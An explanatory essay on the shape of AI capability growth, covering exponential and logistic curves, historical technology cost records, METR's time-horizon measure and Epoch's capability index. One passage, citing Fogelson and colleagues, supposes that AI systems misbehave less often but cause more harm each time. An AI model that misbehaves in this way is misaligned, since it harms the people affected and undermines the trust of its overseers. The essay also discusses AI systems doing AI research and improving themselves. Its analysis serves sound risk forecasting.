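# The shape of AI capability growth, and how entry thresholds and adaptation affect technology risk

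## What do linear, exponential and bounded growth mean, and what are an entry threshold and adaptivity?

Forecasting the risk of a technology means estimating when it will be able to do serious harm, who will be able to use it that way, and how well defences will hold. Governments and scholars asked these questions about nuclear weapons, pathogens and computer viruses long before artificial intelligence (AI). Such a forecast starts with the technology's *capability*, which is what it can do, as scored by a stated measure. A capability that is harmless today may become dangerous in two years or in twenty, and much of the disagreement about the timing is about the shape of the curve that capability follows over time.

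Suppose the best AI system scores 10 on a test of hacking skill, last year's best scored 5, and serious harm becomes possible at 80. The scores of 5 and 10 fit linear, exponential and bounded growth equally well. If the score keeps rising by 5 points a year, it will reach 80 in 14 years. If it keeps doubling every year, it will reach 80 in 3 years. If it levels off at 60, it will never reach 80.

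### Four shapes of growth

*Linear growth* adds the same amount every year. In symbols, x(t) = x₀ + a·t, where x₀ is today's value, t is the number of years from now and a is the yearly gain. The invented score would run 10, 15, 20, 25. Each doubling takes longer than the last because the yearly gain is a shrinking share of the score. It would take two years to go from 10 to 20, four more to reach 40 and eight more to reach 80.

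*Exponential growth* multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year. The formula is x(t) = x₀·2^(t/D), where D is the *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double. With a doubling time of one year, the score runs 10, 20, 40, 80. Anything that grows in proportion to its own size grows this way, such as money at compound interest. Exponential growth can be slow, although people often use "exponential" to mean "fast". Savings at 1% annual interest grow exponentially and take about 70 years to double.

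Growth is *faster than exponential* when the doubling time itself shrinks. The classic example is the hyperbola, x(t) = C/(T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches a finite date T. With C = 10 and T = 1 year, the invented score reaches 20 after six months, 40 after nine and 80 after ten and a half, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a curve of this family to 24 estimates of world population covering about 2,000 years. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s their equation came closer than many demographers' projections. Although the curve had fitted two millennia of data well, real growth began to fall behind it around 1993, partly because birth rates had dropped.

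Some curves in this class have a finite value on every date. In an essay on AI systems that help build better AI systems, the philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of the double exponential, such as 2^(2^t), which runs 2, 4, 16, 256 and has an ever-shorter doubling time. Ord also doubts that anyone who works with hyperbolic models expects a literal infinity. He thinks they expect the model to fit for a while and then break down.

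*Bounded growth* has a ceiling, and its standard form is the *logistic curve*, an S-shape that starts almost exponentially and then levels off:

x(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the ceiling, k sets the steepness, and m is the date of the *inflection point*, after which the growth per year falls. The growth rate is k·x·(1 − x/L). While x is far below the ceiling, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches L, that term approaches 0, and so does growth. In a population, the term represents overcrowding, which barely affects growth at first but eventually almost stops it. With a ceiling of 60, the invented score gains about 8, 11, 11, 9 and 5 points in the next five years, and the inflection point comes after two years, at half the ceiling.

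The time that the invented score needs to double from 10, and then to double twice more, differs greatly between the shapes:

| Shape | Formula | Reaches 20 | Reaches 40 | Reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10 + 5t | 2 years | 6 years | 14 years |
| Exponential | 10·2^t | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| Hyperbolic | 10/(1 − t) | 6 months | 9 months | 10.5 months |
| Logistic, ceiling 60 | 60/(1 + 5·2.2^(−t)) | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | never |
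| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | 1,000/(1 + 99·2.01^(−t)) | 1.0 years | 2.0 years | 3.1 years |

The last row matters for arguments about AI. With a ceiling of 1,000, the score passes 80 only one month later than it would on an endless exponential. People often answer a worrying exponential by observing, correctly, that no exponential lasts for ever, but a ceiling is reassuring only if it lies below the level where the harm begins, or close enough above it to slow the approach.

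### Why an exponential looks straight on a logarithmic axis

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a *logarithmic axis* they stand for equal factors, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 40 to 80. Taking the logarithm of the exponential formula gives

log x(t) = log x₀ + t·(log 2)/D

which is the equation of a straight line, with a slope that depends only on the doubling time. The base-10 logarithms of 10, 20, 40 and 80 are 1.0, 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9, and the steps are equal. Linear growth bends over on such an axis (10, 15, 20 and 25 become 1.00, 1.18, 1.30 and 1.40). A hyperbola bends upwards, and a logistic curve starts out straight and then turns flat.

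This makes the logarithmic axis useful for testing the shape of growth, and it lets one chart show values that differ by factors of thousands. But it also makes important differences look small, since two points close together near the top of the chart may differ by more than the whole range of values below them.

### Time, input and effect

Someone who says that a technology "is improving exponentially" may mean that its capability grows exponentially over time, that its capability grows exponentially with the resources put into it, or that its effects on the world grow exponentially. These are separate relationships, and they can differ greatly, as computer chess shows.

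Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year in Elo, the rating system that chess players use, which is linear growth. The computing power they used grew by 38% a year, which is exponential growth, and a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. On a logarithmic scale, 38% growth is 0.14 of a tenfold increase, so a year's growth in computing power corresponds to about 34 points (0.14 × 242), most of the average yearly gain.

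So an exponentially rising input gave a linear output. This is a severe case of *diminishing returns*, in which each further gain requires more input than the one before. Every 242 points took ten times as much computing as the previous 242. The structure of the game accounts for much of this. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, a program that looks four moves ahead must evaluate 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead must evaluate a million. Thompson and his co-authors found a similar relationship in weather forecasting, where ten times the computing power improved three-day forecasts by a third of a degree. Such a steady trend can continue only while the input keeps multiplying. For decades Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, made that affordable.

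In an analysis by Thompson and colleagues, computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in chess performance. That figure probably overstates the contribution of hardware, because programs and machines improved over the same decades and a regression cannot easily separate their effects. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study suggesting that a modern chess program running on a 1994 desktop computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion at the time.

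Whether progress in chess is linear or exponential also depends on which measure you care about. Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's odds of winning. On the usual Elo scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so a gain of 37.6 points a year raises a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 24% a year. The same programs therefore improved linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds over the same years.

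The effect on human players shows bounded growth, because an expected score can't exceed 100%. By 2021 the best chess program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached. If we take that gap at face value, the program would have an expected score of about 98% against the strongest human. Another 400 points would take many times more computing and raise this only to 99.8%. Someone who only wants to beat a grandmaster has had no need of a better program for years.

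AI measurements behave in the same way. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) considers a system that must get many steps right in a row. If it errs on 1% of steps, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length to 138 steps. Accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.5% and can never pass 100%, while task length has no ceiling. On a common estimate of how AI models improve with *compute* (the amount of calculation used to train or run them), each halving of the error rate takes about 90 times more training compute. A developer who multiplied compute by a fixed factor every year would therefore see accuracy flatten and task length grow exponentially, even though both measures reflect the same underlying progress.

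*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) defines the time horizon, a prominent AI measure, as how long humans take to do the tasks that a system completes on its own half the time. The shape of its growth is disputed, since *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a logistic curve to time-horizon data that others read as exponential.

A benchmark score can also understate effects. Fogelson and colleagues consider AI systems that misbehave in a falling share of cases but do more damage each time because they are more capable. If misbehaviour becomes half as frequent and three times as harmful, the score improves but the expected harm rises by half.

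### The frontier, the entry threshold and adaptivity

The *frontier* is the best capability that anyone has reached by a given date. In chess in the 1990s, the frontier was Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second and beat Kasparov.

The *entry threshold* is the minimum money, material, equipment, knowledge and skill an actor needs to use a capability. Beating the world chess champion once took a supercomputer and a team of engineers, but now it takes a cheap smartphone. The frontier of chess also rose in that time, but this made no difference to the phone's owner, because beating a human champion is a fixed goal and the threshold for it had already dropped sharply.

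Fogelson and her colleagues prove this for any capability score that has an upper limit. If one developer's spending on computing grows exponentially and another's stays flat, both still benefit from better hardware and algorithms, but the second climbs the same curve more slowly. The gap between their scores first widens, then shrinks towards zero as the leader nears the limit. The leader may stay ahead permanently if the score has no upper limit. The proof assumes that improvements in hardware and methods reach everyone at the same rate. A company that keeps its best methods secret can delay others from catching up, perhaps for a long time, but not forever as long as some progress is shared.

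The hardest part of the threshold to meet varies by capability. *AI and Cheap Weapons* expresses particular concern about weapons whose cost lies mostly in technical expertise rather than physical materials. Good advice from an AI can substitute for years of training, but not for materials such as enriched uranium.

*Adaptivity* is the ability of an attacker, a defender or a technology to change its behaviour in response to obstacles. For example, when a filter blocks a certain phrase in junk email, the senders reword it, and the filter's makers then train the filter on the new wording. A river, by contrast, does not change its behaviour to get past a flood barrier. Adaptivity also limits how well a fixed score can measure danger. Fogelson and colleagues suggest that for some harms, such as walking a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, most of the damage becomes possible once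 a model passes a certain level, and further improvement adds little. But they say the ability to adapt to active defenders may have no such level, because success depends on what the defenders can do.

The shape of growth determines when a danger first appears, which is when someone at the frontier reaches the harmful level (80 in the invented case). The entry threshold determines who can cause the harm, whether three laboratories or anyone with a laptop. Adaptivity determines how well defences hold, because a safeguard that stops today's method of attack may do nothing against an attacker who looks for another. The three also interact over time. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) observes that much defence planning has a long horizon. A defence that takes ten years to build is ready four years early if the score grows by 5 points a year, but seven years late if the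 score doubles every year.

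## How did capability grow in earlier technologies?

Researchers have used decades of yearly cost records for many older technologies to test which growth formulas would have forecast later costs well, and how far ahead. Most of the records give the inflation-adjusted price of a fixed unit, such as a transistor, a kilowatt-hour or a tonne of plastic, because no single number measures the performance of a car or a computer. When the price of a unit halves, a dollar buys twice as much, so an exponential fall in price is exponential growth in what a given budget can buy.

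### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, *Moore's law* holds that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year:

p(t) = p₀·e^(−μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost and μ is the yearly rate of improvement. Time is the only variable, so the formula implies that the technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of what people do.

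*Wright's law* is older. Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of aeroplanes, proposed in 1936 that cost depends on how many units manufacturers have ever made:

p = B·x^(−w)

In this formula, x is cumulative production, and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x cuts the cost by the same percentage, however long it takes. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

Suppose a product's cost falls by 10% a year while the total number ever made doubles every three years. Cost then falls by 27% with each doubling, so Moore's law, which relates cost to time, and Wright's law, which relates it to the total made, both fit the record perfectly. Their forecasts differ only if the growth rate of production changes. If the total starts to double every 18 months, Wright's law implies that cost will fall by 19% a year, while Moore's law still implies 10%.

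If cumulative production grows exponentially, so that x(t) = x₀·e^(gt), then t = ln(x/x₀)/g. Substituting this into Moore's formula gives p = p₀·(x/x₀)^(−μ/g), which is Wright's law with w = μ/g. Sahal made this point in 1979, and Nagy, Farmer and colleagues confirmed it on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). In almost every case, production had grown roughly exponentially and the measured w was close to μ/g.

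These records therefore can't show whether time or production drives progress, which matters for policy. If production drives it, as in Wright's law, a government could speed up a useful technology by buying more of it, or slow a dangerous one by restricting production. Neither would work if progress depended only on time, as in a literal Moore's law.

### How well did the formulas forecast?

Nagy and his co-authors compared six formulas: Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year lag, a formula based only on annual production (which represents economies of scale) and two hybrids. Their data covered chemicals, computer hardware, energy and a few other products, with 10 to 39 years of figures for each. For every past year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data only, forecast the later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This method, called hindcasting,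 guards against formulas that fit past data well but forecast badly. The researchers dropped one of the hybrids for this reason.

Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law, and the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction. Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

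They measured error as the logarithm of the ratio between forecast and actual cost. The square root of this error was already large at short horizons and then grew linearly, by about 2.5% for each further year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. The forecast was uncertain by a factor of about two after 11 years and about five after 21.

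Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived such errors from a model of progress itself. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a *random walk with drift*:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the cost changes by a steady drift μ (negative for an improving technology) plus a random shock n. Because this is a random walk, a bad year is a permanent setback and later progress starts from the worse position, whereas in an ordinary trend model the cost soon returns to the trend line. Shocks therefore accumulate, and forecasts become less accurate further into the future, even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

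In practice the forecaster has to estimate the drift from the last m yearly changes. For a forecast τ years ahead, the expected squared error, measured against the technology's own yearly variation, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. The drift error becomes the larger source once τ exceeds m, meaning that the forecast covers a longer period than the past data. With only five yearly changes as data, the typical forecast error is about nine times as large at 20 years as at one year.

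Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. Errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple model implies. A version of the model in which years of unusually fast or slow cost decline tended to be followed by similar years fitted well. The data included sudden changes of trend, but they were too small or too rare to make forecasting useless.

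Exponential improvement turned out to be common, but its speed varied enormously. The table converts some of their estimates into yearly percentages:

| Technology | Years of data | Change in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
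| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | 23 | no significant trend | – |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | – |

The technologies that improved fastest also improved most erratically. In DNA sequencing, a typical year's shock could more than double or more than halve the cost relative to the trend.

The errors went in both directions. In Farmer and Lafond's data, progress was slightly slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than about 11 years ahead. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which costs tended to fall faster than both experts and formulas predicted.

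### What did steady progress cost?

A technology can improve at a steady rate while the research effort needed to sustain that rate grows. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from an equation common in growth economics, in which a technology's growth rate equals the number of researchers times their productivity. They counted "effective researchers" by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, which gives the number of people the budget could hire. Chip density kept doubling about every two years, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. So research productivity, as they define it, fell by about 7% a year.

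Yields of major US crops grew at a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009 while research effort rose between sixfold and 24-fold, according to figures cited in Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*. But for long periods, roughly constant research kept cotton and wheat yields growing at a constant rate, according to New Things Under the Sun's *Micro and macro evidence on the productivity of R&D over time*.

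The main dispute is about what counts as one idea. Bloom and his co-authors assume that an idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) calculate research productivity as if each idea added a fixed number of transistors instead. Chips in 2014 were gaining transistors more than a million times faster than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold. They also object that Bloom's team used fixed amounts for life expectancy because it rises linearly, but percentages for crop yields, which also rise linearly.

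In their reply, Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They claim that exponential growth is getting harder to sustain, and a field where exponentially growing research produces only linear gains would strengthen that claim. This reply is enough for forecasting. Guzey's team may well be right that nobody has measured "ideas", but they agree that the unit doesn't affect whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

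The figure of 18 is less secure, because it includes all the big chip firms' research spending. Only about 10% of Intel's patents in the 2010s concerned semiconductors, and a narrower count by Bloom's team reduced the increase to a factor of eight. Guzey and colleagues suggest that the increase could vanish if semiconductor research now serves twice as many purposes and the most gifted engineers have moved to software. But they offer this as a hypothetical exercise and find it very unlikely that the required effort stayed constant. Research effort did rise, though by an uncertain amount.

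Density may also be the wrong measure of output. Clancy's review for the OECD, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, cites an argument that chip makers have put much of their effort into other goals, such as energy efficiency, on which progress remains strong. Fort and colleagues, whose work is reported in Asterisk, counted patents per research dollar and found no decline since 1977. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, tripled. On this view, inventors are as productive as ever, but markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth. Patent counts are also an imperfect measure, since firms now seem more inclined to patent their inventions.

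Clancy nonetheless finds wide agreement that constant percentage gains have usually required growing research effort. Whether a technology slows down then depends on whether effort grows fast enough, as it did in chips for half a century.

### Airspeed and successive S-curves

Guzey's team also object that the largest advances come from replacing a technology. Someone who studied only horse breeding would have found steep diminishing returns and overlooked the car.

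Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* tentatively attributes the rise in the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine, beginning with propellers and turbojets. Engineers improved each type along its own logistic curve until it neared its physical limit, and then a better type took over. The last generation, which the essay identifies as ramjets, reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough economic reason to develop a successor, and the record has stood since.

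A series of S-curves can look like a single exponential. If four engine types each had a speed ceiling twice as high as the last, and each arrived as its predecessor flattened, top speed plotted over a century would seem to double at regular intervals. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to propeller aircraft could have predicted their limit correctly but badly underestimated how fast later aircraft would fly. A forecaster who extended the overall trend would have been right until the last engine type neared its ceiling, and would have overestimated top speed from then on.

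Computing went through a longer series of replacements, from mechanical gears to relays, vacuum tubes and then transistors. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of 50 years or less. Replacing one technology with another can therefore speed up improvement as well as prolong it.

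Physics limited the airspeed each engine type could reach, but whether another type followed depended on demand. An engineer could have calculated the limit of a ramjet, but predicting that no government or airline would pay for the next step required a judgement about economics.

### The "curve of capability"

In online debates about self-improving AI, one sceptic turned this kind of evidence into a general rule, the "curve of capability". It states that each doubling of input buys a fixed number of doublings of output, and never more. In symbols:

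output = c·input^k

On a graph with two logarithmic axes, this rule is a straight line with slope k. The sceptic was arguing against the idea that an AI could improve itself explosively, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. On this argument, no such explosion can happen if the line never bends upwards. Sustained growth above the line would refute the rule if it occurred in a field whose output helps produce the next round of improvement.

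Wright's law has this form, with cumulative production as the input, so the 62 technologies offer some support. Chips also fit this form. The transistor count doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the slope is roughly five. Using the narrower count of researchers, the slope is closer to seven.

Whether chess fits the rule depends on how performance is measured. Elo ratings rise steadily with each tenfold increase in computing power, but by less than the rule predicts, while the odds of winning fit the rule with a slope of 0.6. Someone who can choose the measure after seeing the results can therefore make the rule fit many results that seem to contradict it. Airspeed fits the rule for only part of its history. Near the limit of an engine type, extra effort added almost no speed, and then a new type started a new trend.

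The rule describes many technologies fairly well, but it doesn't support the sceptic's conclusion. Growth can be explosive even when the line is straight, if the output supplies the next round of input. Suppose that AI systems did all AI research, and that research effort grew in proportion to their capability. If the slope, k, were above one, each doubling would come sooner than the last. If k were below one, growth would be slower than exponential. The rule doesn't determine the value of k. The historical cases don't show what would happen either, because people did the research in all of them, even when computers helped to design better computers.

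### What follows for AI

For an improving technology with a good cost record, steady exponential progress is a reasonable starting assumption. It is a better guess than that the trend will stop next year or that it will speed up. The record also gives some idea of how quickly confidence should fall as forecasts look further ahead. Astral Codex Ten dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, about seven years ago. With a record of that length, Farmer and Lafond's formula implies that most of the error in a three-year forecast would come from future shocks, while most of the error in a ten-year forecast would come from having misjudged the trend itself.

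The assumption is weaker for AI than for solar panels, because these studies measured the cost of making a product that stayed the same. The closest match in AI is the falling price of a given level of performance, which is relevant to the entry threshold. But a new frontier model may do things that no earlier model could do at any price. The airspeed record is a better comparison for that kind of progress, though it is only one case.

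The samples also favour technologies that improved. Nagy's team used whatever data they could find, and Farmer and Lafond removed the 13 technologies without a clear improvement. Inventions that never reached the market left no cost series. Comparing AI with other technologies that improved is fair because AI has already improved rapidly. But costs halved in ten months for DNA sequencing and in 35 years for milk, so AI's rate of improvement can only be estimated from its own data.

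The assumption depends on inputs continuing to grow and on capability not reaching a ceiling. Inputs did keep growing for chips, and in some fields of machine learning, research effort has grown about tenfold without any visible acceleration in progress. It is hard to predict when growth will reach a ceiling, and forecasters have repeatedly been too early in predicting that solar power growth and the fall in birth rates would level off. A forecast that AI capability will level off before it becomes dangerous needs a specific reason, such as a physical limit, a shortage of inputs or a lack of demand.

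## What shape does AI progress have on each measure?

Figures for AI's rate of progress usually come from one of two series. METR, a nonprofit, publishes time horizons, and the best models' horizon doubles every few months. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), a single score estimated from a model's results on many benchmarks, and the best models gain about 14 points on it each year. The two series cover much the same models over the same years, but METR's is exponential and Epoch's is close to a straight line, mostly because the two organisations built their scales differently.

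### How METR builds a time horizon

METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite it used for most of 2026 contained 228 tasks, ranging from single steps that take a person seconds to projects that take 16 hours or more. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

METR then hires skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have an average of about five years' relevant experience, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A task's length is the average time of the successful attempts. The professionals have little or no background in the project, so a "two-hour task" is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the code might finish much sooner.

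Next, each AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR records how often it succeeds. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to the decline:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives 1/2 when t equals h. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

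The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model has an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person 27 minutes and a 50% chance of completing tasks that take 4 hours 49 minutes. The odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1 as task length doubles 3.4 times, so each doubling divides the odds by about 1.5. If that rate holds for longer tasks, Opus 4.5 would complete about 31% of tasks that take a person 19 hours.

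In the last step, METR plots the models' horizons on a logarithmic axis against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. In a talk that AI Engineer summarises, METR's Joel Becker put the 50% horizon of Claude 3 Opus at about 4 minutes and that of o1-preview at about 15. The two models came out six months apart in 2024, so the horizon doubled almost twice in that time.

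### The series so far

Most of the values below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The value for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval, where given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
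| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

From GPT-3.5 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew by a factor of 1,440, or about ten and a half doublings. The last two intervals are so wide because the suite had few tasks hard enough for these models. METR needs many tasks that a model fails in order to estimate the length at which success drops to 50%, and only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the suite nearly saturated. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, but Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

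METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A rise from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September would mean one doubling every four months, so the trend seems to have continued beyond the range of the old suite.

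METR found it much harder to plot progress on work that needs judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, though Newsroom America reports that the newest models had moved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) had used a set of such arguments in September as one of only five tasks in its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the November report, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

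### Rival doubling times

Small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in yearly growth:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original long-run estimate | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2024, original task suite | 109 days | 10-fold |
| Since 2024, suite of January 2026 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| Report of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

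METR noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this.

The doubling time fell from 109 to 89 days entirely because METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of existing models on a changed set of tasks. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would naturally produce a slightly different trend. The method is therefore not precise enough to give a doubling time to the nearest day.

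Errors in the human times affect the horizon estimates more than their growth trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several treatments of those times. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor shifts the whole line on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope.

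The slope would change if the error grew with task length. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that more skilled people may have done the harder tasks, which only METR's unpublished data could test. Those tasks would then look too short, and the horizon would have grown faster than the chart shows. If the people on the longest tasks were twice as fast as those on the shortest, the series would gain about one doubling beyond its current ten or so, shortening the doubling time by roughly a tenth.

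### Why one benchmark traces an S-curve

An ordinary benchmark can't record steady progress for long because its score stops at 100%. Epoch describes the relationship between a model and a benchmark with another logistic formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.2, and let the best model's capability rise by 14 points every year:

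| Year | Capability | Score on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 136 | 6% |
| 3 | 150 | 50% |
| 4 | 164 | 94% |
| 5 | 178 | 99.6% |

The models improve by the same amount each year, but someone who followed only this test would conclude that progress surged in years 3 and 4 and stopped in year 5. Faulty questions can make scores level off sooner, because a model can't get full marks by answering correctly if the answer key is wrong.

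### How Epoch estimates the ECI

Epoch uses the same formula in reverse. It starts with scores for about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, with many gaps, and searches for the values of C, D and α that together best reproduce those scores. Models tested on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two, so the index can keep rising after models reach the top of the old one, provided that people keep writing harder benchmarks. The index's zero and unit are arbitrary. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 because Epoch changed the scale.

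Rearranging the formula helps to explain why the index rises roughly in a straight line:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the model's odds of success. Each extra ECI point therefore multiplies those odds by a fixed factor on any given benchmark, as an Elo point does in chess. If models' odds grow exponentially, their ECI grows linearly. The formula doesn't imply that the odds will grow exponentially, so the straight line is a finding about AI models, but this growth appears as a line because ECI measures odds on a logarithmic scale.

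The line seems to have become steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data, used each to predict later scores, and compared the errors, mainly over the next six months. It tested four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark. On the first three, the best predictions came from two separate lines, one for ordinary models and one for *reasoning models*, which appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

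Epoch offers two explanations for why WeirdML V2 is the exception. The benchmark allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a kind of setting AI companies have not concentrated their training on. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. Epoch does not claim a precise growth rate for the other three series, because several other accelerating curves predicted them about as well as the pair of lines did.

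The line could have steepened without any change in the models' general rate of improvement. Many of the benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If the tests shift towards what new models do best, an index built from them will bend upwards. METR's suite has a similar change, from very short tasks to longer ones, and the best models passed that point at about the same time. If these changes steepened both series, their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than it seems.

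WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark with no such join, so its straight line is consistent with both the sceptic's account and Epoch's. The evidence supports faster progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can reward models for being right, but there is much less evidence about other work.

More recent company figures are slightly above Epoch's trend. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's in-house version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 a year since late 2024 on Epoch's version. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress on well-specified tests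 at very roughly twice its earlier pace, though Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

### The same progress on two axes

Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites a rule of thumb that connects the two series: among the models METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, that gives

14 / 5 = 2.8 doublings a year, and 2^2.8 ≈ 7

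The horizon grows sevenfold a year, doubling every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's direct measurement. If h is the horizon and C is the ECI score, then h is proportional to 2^(C/5), so linear growth in C means exponential growth in h.

If this continued for five years, the best score would rise by 70 points, say from 150 to 220, and the horizon would grow about 16,000-fold. The same models could then be described as 47% better or 16,000 times better. The 47% figure is meaningless because it depends on where Epoch put the zero on its scale.

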